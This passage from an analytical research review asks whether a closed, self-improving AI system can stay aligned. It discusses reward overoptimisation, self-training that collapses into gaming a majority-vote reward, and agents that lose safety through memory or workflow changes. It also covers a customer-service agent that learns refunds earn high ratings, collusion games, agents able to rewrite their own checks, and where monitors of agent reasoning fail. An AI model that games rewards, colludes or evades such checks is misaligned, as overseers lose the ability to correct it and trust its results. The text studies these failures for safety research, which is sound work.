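If a system isn't closed, its developers can deal with unfamiliar text by collecting new preferences as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each new reward model works as well as the first and that the distances add up. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain increases by βd log k. In the example above, training against a single reward model leaves no gain at d = 7.4, but four stages would leave a gain of about 5.1. The formula must fail for large k, and nobody has shown that the benefit is this large. But the estimate gives some idea of what a closed system might lose, since it can retrain its critic only on judgements it already has or makes itself.

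### How much a fixed stock of judgements can support

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods need no separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using another language model's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

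Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, which is fixed in a closed system that relies on stored human preferences. In their mathematical model, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of known answers that suit a given prompt. With few comparisons, allowing the model to move further brings no extra benefit.

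In the most generous case, where p = 1 and K has no limit, 300,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations. Increasing the number of comparisons a thousandfold, to 300 million, raises that limit by less than a quarter, to 6.4.

A test of the relationship used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the observer and smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, trained on its preferences. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true gain grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

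This ceiling is a problem for a sealed agent guided only by old preferences, but it comes from a simplified model in which comparing two answers gives no information about any other answer. A real critic can generalise from one answer to another and starts with knowledge from pre-training. The ceiling does not apply to a proof checker, because a checker evaluates every new proof afresh.

### Training on majority votes

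A model that grades its own answers can generate unlimited feedback, but the quality of that feedback depends on the model. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of self-grading in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters answered each question 32 times. Each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. They compared this method with reinforcement learning based on the correct answers, testing both on competition problems that the model had not trained on.

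At first the two methods worked about equally well. With two of the three training sets, voting matched the best results from training on correct answers, and with each of the three, its peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, voting's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at three quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed, while training on correct answers continued to help.

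The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The model had started writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This earns the maximum reward under the rule, because 32 identical answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the rule rewards consistency whether or not the answers are correct.

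The collapse involves more than overconfidence about individual questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more likely and it wins the next vote more easily. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward, the most likely answer to a given question eventually becomes certain. That could leave a model with a different fixed answer to each question, most of them right. To collapse as this model did, it has to learn to give the same answer to every question.

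Training on votes rewards a model for agreeing with the majority, a rule it can exploit, and the majority answer can change during training. To separate these two factors, Shafayat and colleagues took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. A model can't earn full reward on these labels by always answering "0", so the changing labels seem to have been essential to the collapse. But fixed labels also preserve the original model's mistakes and can't improve as the agent does.

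Training on easier questions also helped. The researchers kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's answers agreed with each other most often, a selection that didn't require correct answers. The model then trained on this set three times without collapsing, and did about as well as one trained on correct answers to the full set. A closed system could use this method too, but leaving out questions on which an agent's answers disagree may also leave out much of what it has yet to learn.

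The collapse isn't limited to one model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in later experiments with three other models from the same Qwen family. A method that also used rephrased versions of each question kept the votes accurate throughout those experiments. But a model that gives the same answer to everything would also agree with itself on rephrased questions, so rephrasing probably makes this strategy harder to find without removing the reward for it.

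Success also depends on the model's earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, find that Qwen models benefit from self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, which their pre-training data covered heavily. Llama models, whose pre-training was less suitable, tended to reach high rewards quickly without getting much better at new problems. Training one of them on written-out reasoning beforehand helped it improve on new problems, but training on solutions alone did not. The promising start in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues may therefore owe a lot to their choice of a model specialised in mathematics.

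### Why votes work at first

Voting works surprisingly well, given that the majority is often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at how mistakes on different questions combine. Each training step uses many questions and changes weights that affect all of them. In the paper's measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that question.

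The effect of the mistakes depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. A hundred equal pushes add up to 100 times the strength of one if they share a direction, but only about 10 times if their directions are unrelated. The researchers found that the useful pushes from correct labels partly shared a direction, while the errors from wrong votes were almost unrelated to one another. In five models, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct answers, within measurement error.

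They also corrupted correct labels on purpose and measured how closely the direction of training still matched the original. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. When they changed a random 20% of the rewards, the value stayed at about 1. When they instead chose the 20% by marking down the longest correct answers and marking up the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29. With 31% changed this way, it was −0.13, so training pushed slightly in the wrong direction. A critic's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to learn from, because many scattered mistakes can do less harm than fewer mistakes that all favour the same kind of answer.

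This explains the good start but doesn't guarantee that it will last. Wilson and colleagues trained one model for 20 steps and tested the most common of its 64 answers to each of 500 problems. That answer was correct 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on correct answers. The difference between the reward and the model's real accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points during training on votes, but stayed at 9 or 10 during training on correct answers. Errors from different steps were also slightly more aligned than chance would predict.

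Their run covered about 5,100 questions, whereas accuracy in the DAPO experiment peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. Their run may therefore have ended before a collapse could begin, although the comparison is loose because the models and step sizes differed.

Fixed labels can prevent one kind of collapse but still teach the agent less as it changes. Votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one, yet they provided much less of the useful training signal.

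### Can a meta-critic keep the feedback aligned?

Schaul also relies on the meta-critic that chooses among language games to keep the feedback aligned. No single game has to reward exactly what the observer wants, as long as the chosen games do more good than harm overall. He thinks noticing bad behaviour after it appears may be much easier than designing games that prevent it.

The collapse on DAPO supports his last point. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to 1% of the training questions were enough to show when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so almost any of them would have shown this. A meta-critic with a sealed set of such answers could reject a game that had started to do harm.

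Using many games could also cancel out mistakes, as using many questions does. Suppose each of 100 games pushes the agent one unit in the right direction and three units in a random wrong direction. The useful pushes add up to 100 and the harmful ones to only about 30. But if every game also pushes the agent half a unit towards confident-sounding answers, those pushes add up to 50, and their total stays half as large as the useful one however many games there are. Games that one model scores, or that the agent invents, could easily share such a bias. Nobody has tested this for a large collection of language games.

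A meta-critic also selects by score, so its mistakes can be exploited like any other critic's. Schaul's proposal has the advantage that choosing among a few thousand games gives much less opportunity for this than choosing among billions of answers. The advantage shrinks if the agent writes its own games and learns which kinds the meta-critic accepts. The agent would then be optimising against the meta-critic, much as the language models in the overoptimisation experiments optimised against their reward models.

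Wang and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which one part of an agent monitors how another part makes decisions and changes its methods when they fail. They also separate a fast process that keeps the agent working towards its goal from a slower one that revises the goal when it proves inadequate. The slower process can ask a human overseer for clarification, whereas a closed system has to settle such questions from its own records. If those records contain only internal scores, the scores may look best just when something has gone wrong, as the rewards from voting did.

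Sealed test questions avoid this trap as long as they remain informative. But designers can include only questions whose answers they know or can check. Once the agent answers all of them correctly, the test can no longer show whether a new game makes it better or worse at harder work. So the meta-critic is most reliable while designers can still test the agent at its level, whereas Schaul's claim is about an agent that goes far past its initial data. In mathematics and programming, exact checkers can keep the meta-critic reliable as the agent improves further, but in other fields it would need some other standard.

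Schaul says that an agent that both invents and chooses its games lacks well-defined feedback for those tasks, and he leaves open whether a measure such as learning progress would keep the agent aligned. For a real superhuman system, he drops the assumption that the system is closed and expects its builders to check the process continually and probably to intervene during training.

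## Whether an isolated system must lose its alignment

The failures of feedback so far happened in particular systems, and a better design might have avoided them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that no design can do so while the system stays isolated. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot have all three of these properties:

- continuous self-evolution: the agents keep learning from their own interactions;
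- complete isolation: no human labels or corrections reach them;
- safety invariance: they stay aligned with human values throughout.

They call this the self-evolution trilemma. If they are right, Schaul's closed agent must eventually become misaligned. Their paper uses "safety" to cover both ethical behaviour and factual accuracy, so the term is broader than a match between internal feedback and the observer's measure. An observer who cares about both would still count a loss of safety as misalignment.

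### The proof

The proof represents safety as a target distribution π\*. This gives each possible text the probability it would have if an ideally safe system were writing. Nearly all of the probability falls on a set S of acceptable texts. If P_t is the distribution of the texts that the agents learn from in round t, their departure from safety is the KL divergence

D(π\*‖P_t) = Σ π\*(z) log [π\*(z)/P_t(z)]

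where the sum runs over all texts z. The divergence grows when the agents neglect texts that the target favours.

In each round the agents write texts, an internal filter may discard some of them, and every agent trains on the N texts that remain. Let Θ_t stand for the agents' weights after t rounds. Isolation means that the next weights depend on the target only through the current ones:

π\* → Θ_0 → Θ_1 → … → Θ_t

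The data processing inequality then gives

I(π\*;Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π\*;Θ_t)

so the agents never hold more information about the target than they did at the start.

The last part of the proof concerns a set A of safe texts that the agents seldom write. If A has a probability of about 1/N, there is a 37% chance that a round's training data contain no text from it. Wang and colleagues assume that if all texts similar to those in A are missing as well, training tends to make A rarer:

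E[P_{t+1}(A)] ≤ (1 − η)P_t(A) + r_N

where η is a number between 0 and 1 and r_N is a remainder. The probability that A loses goes either to unsafe texts or to other safe ones. In the first case the agents become less safe, and in the second their safe behaviour becomes narrower. Either way, the paper concludes, the divergence from the target grows.

### Does the measure capture safety?

The divergence penalises a lack of variety as well as danger, sometimes more heavily. Suppose the target divides its probability equally between two safe replies. One agent gives the first reply 99% of the time and the second 1%. Another gives each safe reply 25% of the time and a dangerous reply the other 50%. The divergence is 1.61 for the first agent and 0.69 for the second, so the first counts as further from safety even though it never gives a dangerous reply.

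The narrowing the proof predicts can therefore raise the divergence without causing any unsafe act. An observer who wants variety may still care about the narrowing, but as a loss of coverage rather than a safety problem.

The information step also needs a small repair, because mutual information measures uncertainty about something, and a single fixed target has none. The step makes sense if π\* stands for one of many standards people might have held, and the agents' initial weights give evidence about which one people do hold.

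### Non-increase is not decrease

Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the information about safety falls with each round. The inequality shows only that this information can't increase, so it may stay the same forever.

An isolated system can preserve its initial information about human standards by keeping an unmodified copy of the original agents. Even a million rounds later, it could still read from the copy whatever information the original weights contained. The proof doesn't cover this case, because every agent in it retrains in every round and Θ_t contains only the current weights. Adding the copy to Θ_t would keep the information constant. If the copy is left out, the next weights can depend on it as well as on Θ_t, so the chain no longer describes the system. Schaul's definition allows such a copy because nothing enters the system after the start.

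The paper's physical argument for decline is that safety is an ordered state and, by the second law of thermodynamics, disorder increases in an isolated physical system. But a computer that receives no information from outside can keep a file unchanged for years. It still draws electricity and gives off heat, so it is not an isolated physical system.

To stay aligned, an isolated system must also act on the information it keeps about the standard. For example, a stored checker could reject unsafe texts before the agents train on them. If the checker is a learned model, the agents may find texts that it wrongly accepts, as in the overoptimisation experiments. The agents must also be unable to change the checker. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that can redesign every part of itself can alter the checks too. A stored checker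 could therefore work for Schaul's basic agent, which need not rewrite its own code, but not for an agent with unlimited control over itself.

### What the main theorem assumes

Even without a stored checker, the theorem's decline follows from its assumption about missing texts. A neural network may keep a behaviour that one round of training leaves out, because training on similar or more general material may preserve it. The assumption rules this out for texts whose whole neighbourhood is missing, but the proof doesn't establish that real networks work this way. The formula also guarantees a decline only if the remainder r_N is small enough. If A has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and η is 0.1, r_N must be below 1 in 100,000.

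The probability of A can fall in every round that misses A without falling on average. If agents copied the proportions in their data exactly, A's probability would rise in the other rounds to about 1.6 times its old value on average, which would balance the losses. Most individual runs would still lose A eventually, which is a reason for concern, but the theorem cannot show this from the formula for missed rounds alone.

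The theorem also assumes that safe behaviour has already become rare. Suppose N is 10,000, and people want a certain behaviour in 1 in 100 texts, but the agents produce it in only 1 in 10,000. These agents were already far from the standard before the theorem applied, and it doesn't explain how they got there.

A behaviour's rarity in the loop is more worrying when the behaviour is also rare under the human standard. An assistant might need to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent only once in 10,000 conversations, and a loop that seldom generates such a request would do little to maintain the refusal. But designers could include a list of dangerous requests before closing the system and have the agents practise on it every round. These cases would then make up a much larger share of the training data, and the system would remain closed.

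The proof has a smaller gap at the end. The paper shows that a lower bound on the divergence rises when probability moves to unsafe texts, but the divergence itself can still fall if it was well above that bound.

Simple counterexamples also rule out a general impossibility claim, because they show that isolation and improvement do not by themselves destroy safety. AlphaZero improved in isolation, and its program allowed only legal moves, so if safety means only making legal moves, its safety never changed. A society of language agents that could output only proofs accepted by a fixed checker would be a similar case. These examples are easy because a short rule can define what counts as safe.

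According to the paper's corollary, isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards a loss of safety once parts of the safe set have become rare. This is more cautious than the abstract. The argument does support a weaker claim in the introduction, that designers can't assume a closed loop will conserve safety.

### Twenty rounds with Qwen3-8B

Wang and colleagues tested two self-evolving systems built from the language model Qwen3-8B. In the first, based on Dr. Zero, a questioner set problems for a solver, and reinforcement learning changed the weights of both. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory that they used in later discussions.

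Each system ran for 20 rounds. After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, using a method that searches for extra text likely to make a model comply. They also tested the agents on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions.

In the reinforcement learning system, the average harmfulness of replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The attacks succeeded more often over time, and the share of TruthfulQA questions answered correctly fell. In the memory system, resistance to attacks declined more slowly but truthfulness declined faster, perhaps because one agent's mistakes spread to the others through the summaries.

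These results show that a loop can lose safety when nothing in it rewards safety. They don't show that isolation caused the loss, because the experiments included no matching system with outside corrections or with a stored safety checker. The tests measured only safety and truthfulness, so they don't show whether the agents were improving at anything, which is the first part of the trilemma. The starting score of 3.6 also means that the attacks were already getting quite harmful replies before the agents had evolved much.

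It is also unclear whether the system was isolated, because Dr. Zero is a method for search agents and Wang and colleagues do not say whether their agents could still search.

### Is Moltbook a closed system?

The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Wang and colleagues treat it as a typical closed society and describe several disturbing episodes. Agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrines for it. Others added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation. One agent published what looked like a secret access key, and the agents that replied joined in the joke but also advised replacing the key. Another group began developing a compressed language of symbols that would be hard for people to read.

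The paper presents one episode as the collapse of an isolated conversation, even though it reports that a human user started the exchange by urging AIs to go on strike and overthrow humanity. An agent replied several times with the same irrelevant praise for the post's "architecture".

Other researchers found human influence throughout the Moltbook network. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the configuration files that the agents follow, and can decide what an agent believes, how it communicates and which subjects it discusses. Some owners leave their agents more freedom than others do.

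*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to separate agents that acted on their own from those that people probably directed. A security breach on 31 January forced the site offline, and this provided a check on the method because the outage affected the two groups differently when they returned. The posts that attracted the most attention, including claims of consciousness, new religions and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting.

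The agents that did act on their own had much less dramatic conversations. About 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents returned each other's comments 23 times less often than people do on human social networks.

Moltbook was therefore not closed in Schaul's sense. A collection of striking episodes also can't show a decline over time, which would require regular measurements of the same agents. Posting on a forum doesn't by itself change an agent's weights, so it is unclear how much these agents were learning.

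### Misevolution

Better evidence comes from experiments that measure agents before and after they change themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour "misevolution". It covers agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the steps and model calls an agent uses for a task, and how they are arranged).

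The experiment closest to a closed system used Absolute Zero, in which a model sets and solves its own programming tasks. Shao and colleagues compared models with 7 and 14 billion weights before and after this training, and all of them became less safe. The researchers then repeated the training for 200 steps on two of the smaller models, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. The training tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before the self-training.

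Determining how much of this decline came from self-generated data would require a matching model trained on human-written tasks. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on harmless data also weakened models' safety. The cause may be any further training that ignores safety, regardless of who writes the tasks.

Agents can also become less safe without any change to their weights. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent, based on a model with 480 billion weights, that summarised strategies from its past work over three rounds. They also tested an agent whose workflow was improved by a search procedure over 20 rounds. They then asked both agents to write harmful code. As a remedy, they told the first agent to treat its memories only as references, and added a safety instruction to the second agent's workflow.

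| What changed | Result on harmful requests | Before | After | After, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generated three solutions and combined them, but the combining step tended to favor the most detailed one. That is often sensible for an ordinary programming task, but for a harmful request it meant choosing working malicious code over a simple simulation.

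A single reward can mislead an agent. A simulated customer service agent behaved stably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The ratings were internal feedback that only roughly matched what the company wanted, and the agent had happened upon a case where the two differed.

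### The Alignment Tipping Process

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied whether experience can override what a model learned in training. In their first experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2 units, or with a programming tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on simple problems and 5 on hard ones. Using the tool therefore increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on a simple one.

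The agents first worked through up to five simple problems, with the results added to their prompt, and then attempted hard ones. The researchers had trained two of the four models to use the tool appropriately, one with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Tool use, no simple problems | Tool use, after five | Accuracy, no simple problems | Accuracy, after five |
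|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The two specially trained models started out more accurate than the ordinary Qwen model and ended slightly less accurate. Although each problem was scored correctly, their experience covered too narrow a range, so a habit that worked on simple problems spread to hard ones.

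The second experiment was a game for eight agents. In each round, an agent could collude with others or refuse. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while agents that refused kept what they had. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the ordinary Qwen3-8B agents colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO training.

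Over three rounds, collusion spread when only two or four agents were needed for it to succeed, and this partly undid the training. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged collusion. Experience could therefore move the agents towards or away from the intended behaviour, depending on what the game rewarded. This is evidence against a general law that safety always declines, but it also means a flawed reward can quickly undo training that seemed to have worked.

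### SEABench

Das and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether self-evolution causes later safety failures. An AI personal assistant works with 89 files of emails, appointments, medical records and other data about a fictional person. It first carries out ordinary tasks and can use feedback to revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch off its ability to change and test it on tasks where habits from the ordinary tasks could do harm. For comparison, they give the same tests to an otherwise identical agent that never changes itself.

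In one case, an agent revised a tool so that it hid sensitive information only on request instead of by default. The change was convenient for the immediate task but dangerous later.

The researchers used a procedure that searched for safety tests that agents failed if they had changed themselves but comparison agents passed. Across all the candidate tasks it generated, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the comparison agents failed 833 (24.3%). This may exaggerate the difference, because the procedure revised its tasks in search of such failures. Comparing the agents on only the selected tasks is less fair. There, the changed agents failed 316 of 720 tests (43.9%) and the comparison agents failed none, but the zero largely reflects how the researchers chose the tasks.

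The agents also became more useful. On the selected tasks, they completed 47.2%, compared with 35.7% for agents that hadn't changed.

SEABench agents get feedback from users, so they are not closed. But they never see their safety scores, so the safety judge is much like Schaul's observer. The customer service agent was in a similar position, since it received ratings but wasn't told what the company thought of its refunds. New information about tasks doesn't keep an agent safe if none of it is about what counts as safe.

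### Safeguards and their tests

Wang and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy for the trilemma but do not test them. A verifier could remove unsafe texts before training. The system could return to an earlier version when it has changed too much. More random sampling or outside data could preserve variety. Agents could regularly forget old or unsafe material. Human review and outside data would open the system, but several of the remedies are compatible with isolation because designers could build in fixed rules, stored earlier versions and random sampling before closing it.

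Reverting to an earlier version requires a way to recognise harmful change. The target distribution is unavailable, so the paper suggests measuring how far the agents have moved from the original model. But an agent must also move away from that model to go far beyond its initial data. A strict limit on this distance would block the progress that Schaul predicts, while a loose one might allow harmful changes along with useful ones.

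Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate safeguard in *SAHOO*. It combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and distribution of outputs into a Goal Drift Index. It also checks whether outputs satisfy preset constraints and estimates the risk that a new cycle will undo earlier progress. The researchers set the weights and thresholds using 54 observations (three cycles on each of 18 tasks), with people judging which changes counted as drift. A closed system could include thresholds set this way.

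Qwen3-8B then went through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The average drift index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36, below the limit of 0.44. Programming and mathematics had no constraint violations, but truthfulness had 170, including 91 fabrications.

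The main results don't compare the loop with and without the safeguards, so they can't show how much the safeguards helped. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many tasks settled before the cycle limit, reporting 173 of 189 (91.5%) in one place and 27.5% in another. The difference between subjects is more informative, because violations appeared where a program can't easily check the constraint, which is also where a closed system would most need protection.

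Das and colleagues monitored an agent's written reasoning for signs of unsafe plans. In a test on one model, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, since a faulty tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning looks safe.

### The asymmetry between ability and goals

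There is a better argument for expecting misalignment than the trilemma. It builds on the point by Schaul that an agent can't correct its own feedback:

1. A closed system can correct mistakes about derivable knowledge, because the means of finding them are already inside it.
2. What the observer wants is a contingent fact. The observer could have wanted something else.
3. If the initial data leave open what the observer wants in some situation, no computation inside the system can settle it.
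4. As the agent becomes more capable, it meets situations that the initial data did not anticipate.
5. Therefore its abilities can keep growing while some of its mistakes about the goal remain, and these come to matter more.

Suppose designers give an agent 10,000 of the observer's verdicts on which personal details an assistant may share, then isolate the system. Two standards fit all the verdicts. One allows the assistant to share anything already public. The other does too, except when combining public facts would reveal something private, such as an illness. When the observer gave the verdicts, no assistant could combine facts well enough for this difference to matter, but the agent later learns to. If the verdicts make the two standards equally likely, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the right one, however long it thinks.

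Unlike the trilemma, this argument works even if the system keeps all its information about the observer, because the agent's new abilities can create more questions that this information doesn't cover. The argument needs only that the information not increase, which the data processing inequality does establish.

Ignorance about goals also does different damage from ignorance about the world. An agent that doesn't know whether a drug works may fail to recommend a good treatment, but an agent with a mistaken reward gets better at doing the wrong thing as it becomes more capable.

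The second step needs a qualification. The agent can correct some mistakes about the goal from inside, because it may have overlooked what the sealed verdicts imply. With more thought, it might notice that the observer consistently protected people from unexpected exposure and conclude that the second standard fits better. The only questions it cannot settle are those that the evidence leaves open.

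### Could the initial statement be rich enough?

A defender of Schaul can reply that a good initial statement of the goal would leave few such questions. The rules of chess determine the result of every finished game, including games that the people who wrote the rules never imagined. The goal "prove this theorem in Lean" is equally complete. For broader goals, a model trained on much of the internet starts with a large record of what people value, argue about and regret. Better reasoning could help the agent apply this record more accurately, so its alignment might even improve after the system closes.

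The designers could also tell the agent to do whatever the observer would approve of. This is the right goal, but the agent still has to predict that approval from old evidence. The instruction also doesn't help if the observer's views change later, because the agent would not find out.

Another option is to have the agent hold back when the evidence about the goal is unclear. In the privacy example, it could decline to combine the facts. This would limit the harm but reduce performance somewhat, and it works only if the agent recognises that the evidence is unclear. An agent that was confidently wrong would go ahead. Internal feedback would also have to keep rewarding caution as the agent changed.

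The strength of the reply therefore depends on the task. For formal proof, the initial statement can settle almost everything. For legal advice or government policy, new abilities are likely to raise questions people have never faced, and a larger record of past opinions may not settle them. Designers would also struggle to know in advance whether their statement was complete, because the situations that would expose a gap may not exist yet.

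Outside checks of the kind Schaul recommends in practice would address many of these gaps, and they need not carry much information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 20 well-chosen questions could in principle identify one standard out of about a million equally likely ones.

But once the builders use the results of such checks to correct the agent or its critic, the system is no longer closed. If they instead restart it with a better critic, the new system may be closed, but its initial data include what they learned from the old one.

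## What would count as evidence

A self-trained agent's score can go up for at least three reasons. The agent may have learned to do something new, become more reliable at something it could already do, or drawn on knowledge from outside the loop. An experiment can distinguish these only if the researchers settle most of its details before the system is closed.

### Sealing the system

Researchers would begin by listing everything in the system at the start: the model's weights, the text it was trained on (as far as that is known), and every program, checker, prompt, stored document and practice problem. This list defines the initial data the agent has to outgrow. Yang and colleagues sort a self-improving model's training data into material from existing collections, experience from an environment, and text the model generates itself. A closed system can use all three, provided the collections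 and the environment are on the list, which allows a code interpreter but rules out a live website.

No information may enter after that. Cutting the network connection is easier than keeping out the information researchers add when they use test results to choose a model, a training setting or a stopping point. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model 16 times on stored answers with randomly assigned rewards. The model started at 13.5% on arithmetic problems and gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run ended at 80.0%. Picking that run takes only four bits of information, but it raises the reported gain from 4.5 points to 66.5. Researchers should therefore report the average over all runs, or let the system choose a run using its own internal feedback.

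The observer should test the system on problems written after it closed. The observer can also ask about later events that reasoning alone can't determine, such as sports results. Better reasoning might raise the score on these questions slightly, since an agent can learn to predict that favourites will win, but a large rise would mean that outside information is reaching the system.

### What to compare the agent with

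One way to evaluate the agent is to compare it with the untrained model, given as much computation as the agent used. Suppose the learning loop uses as much computation as generating a million answers, and the test has 500 questions. The untrained model then gets 2,000 extra attempts at each question. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has an 86% chance of solving it at least once. Where an exact checker can pick out the correct answer, the agent has to beat this result to show that its training was worth the computation.

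The agent is trained only once, so comparisons that include training compute favor it more as it answers more questions. The most informative figure to report is therefore the number of attempts the untrained model needs to match the agent. Without a checker, researchers would have to report both how often the model produced a correct answer and how often it chose one, because the pass@k results described earlier measure only how often it produced one.

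A comparison with oracle supervision shows how much the agent loses by relying on internal feedback. In the knights-and-knaves experiments, for example, the models improved more with correct labels than with their own judgement. If runs with oracle feedback and runs with internal feedback stall at the same level, the cause must be something other than the feedback, perhaps the variety of the data or the size of the model.

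Researchers should also train a copy of the agent with random rewards. Mao and colleagues prove that if each reward is a coin toss that ignores the answer, and no training decision depends on which answers are right, then changing the answer key would not affect the training. Random rewards therefore can't teach the agent which answers are correct, so any gain from training with them must come from something else. Shuffling the rewards in the zero-data experiment served a similar purpose.

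The experiment also has to run well past the two or three rounds that produced most of the gains from self-judgement. A percentage score becomes less useful as it approaches 100%, so the test should arrange problems by difficulty and record the hardest level at which the agent solves at least half the problems. An agent that progresses from puzzles with four people to puzzles with five, six and seven is still growing, while one that only improves on four-person puzzles is approaching a plateau. Researchers should define a plateau beforehand, for instance as five rounds without a gain larger than the measurement error.

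### A second hidden measure

To detect gradual misalignment, the observer can plot the agent's internal score against its score on the hidden test. If the internal score keeps rising while the hidden test score stalls or falls, the feedback has stopped tracking what the observer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring. In one study, a model trained on programming tasks with incomplete tests raised its training reward by 8.37 points, while its accuracy on separate problems hardly changed.

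This comparison fails if the hidden test has the same weakness as the internal feedback. Gupta and Joshi describe logic problems in which a model must find a rule that sorts examples into groups. The checker tested only how the examples were sorted, and trained models learned to list the right group for each example without finding a rule. A hidden test with the same kind of checker would have accepted these answers too. The observer therefore also needs a different kind of measure, such as testing whether the stated rule sorts new examples correctly.

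Another test is to reword an agent's answers before scoring them. In one surveyed study, 43% of a model's reward gain disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses, so much of the gain had depended on style.

The second measure can include safety, as in SEABench. This measure also needs checking as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one learned checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

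### What three explanations predict

The table compares real growth with sharpening and with hidden import. Hidden import covers knowledge that enters during the run and knowledge that the model had from the start but that is missing from the list, such as memorised test answers.

| Measure | Real growth | Sharpening | Hidden import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test, one attempt per question | Rises | Rises | Rises |
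| Untrained model with equal computation and many attempts | Falls behind, especially on hard problems | Catches up | Catches up if the answers were in its weights, falls behind if they arrived later |
| Problems written after the closure | Gain remains | Gain remains | Memorised answers no longer help |
| Facts that arose after the closure | Little change | Little change | Score rises if information is getting in |
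| Copy trained with random rewards | Gains little | May gain a lot | May gain a lot |
| Copy trained with correct labels | Closed agent keeps up as problems get harder | Closed agent falls behind on hard problems | Closed agent may keep up despite poor feedback |
| Many rounds | Agent solves harder and harder problems | Levels off near what the untrained model can solve in many attempts | Continues while there is information to draw on |

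Most papers emphasise the score at one attempt per question, which rises under all three explanations. The other rows are stronger evidence together than separately, because a real agent may gain in more than one way at once. The table omits the second hidden measure because none of the three explanations predicts it. An agent can make real progress in mathematics and still drift away from what the observer wants.

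### When random rewards raise scores

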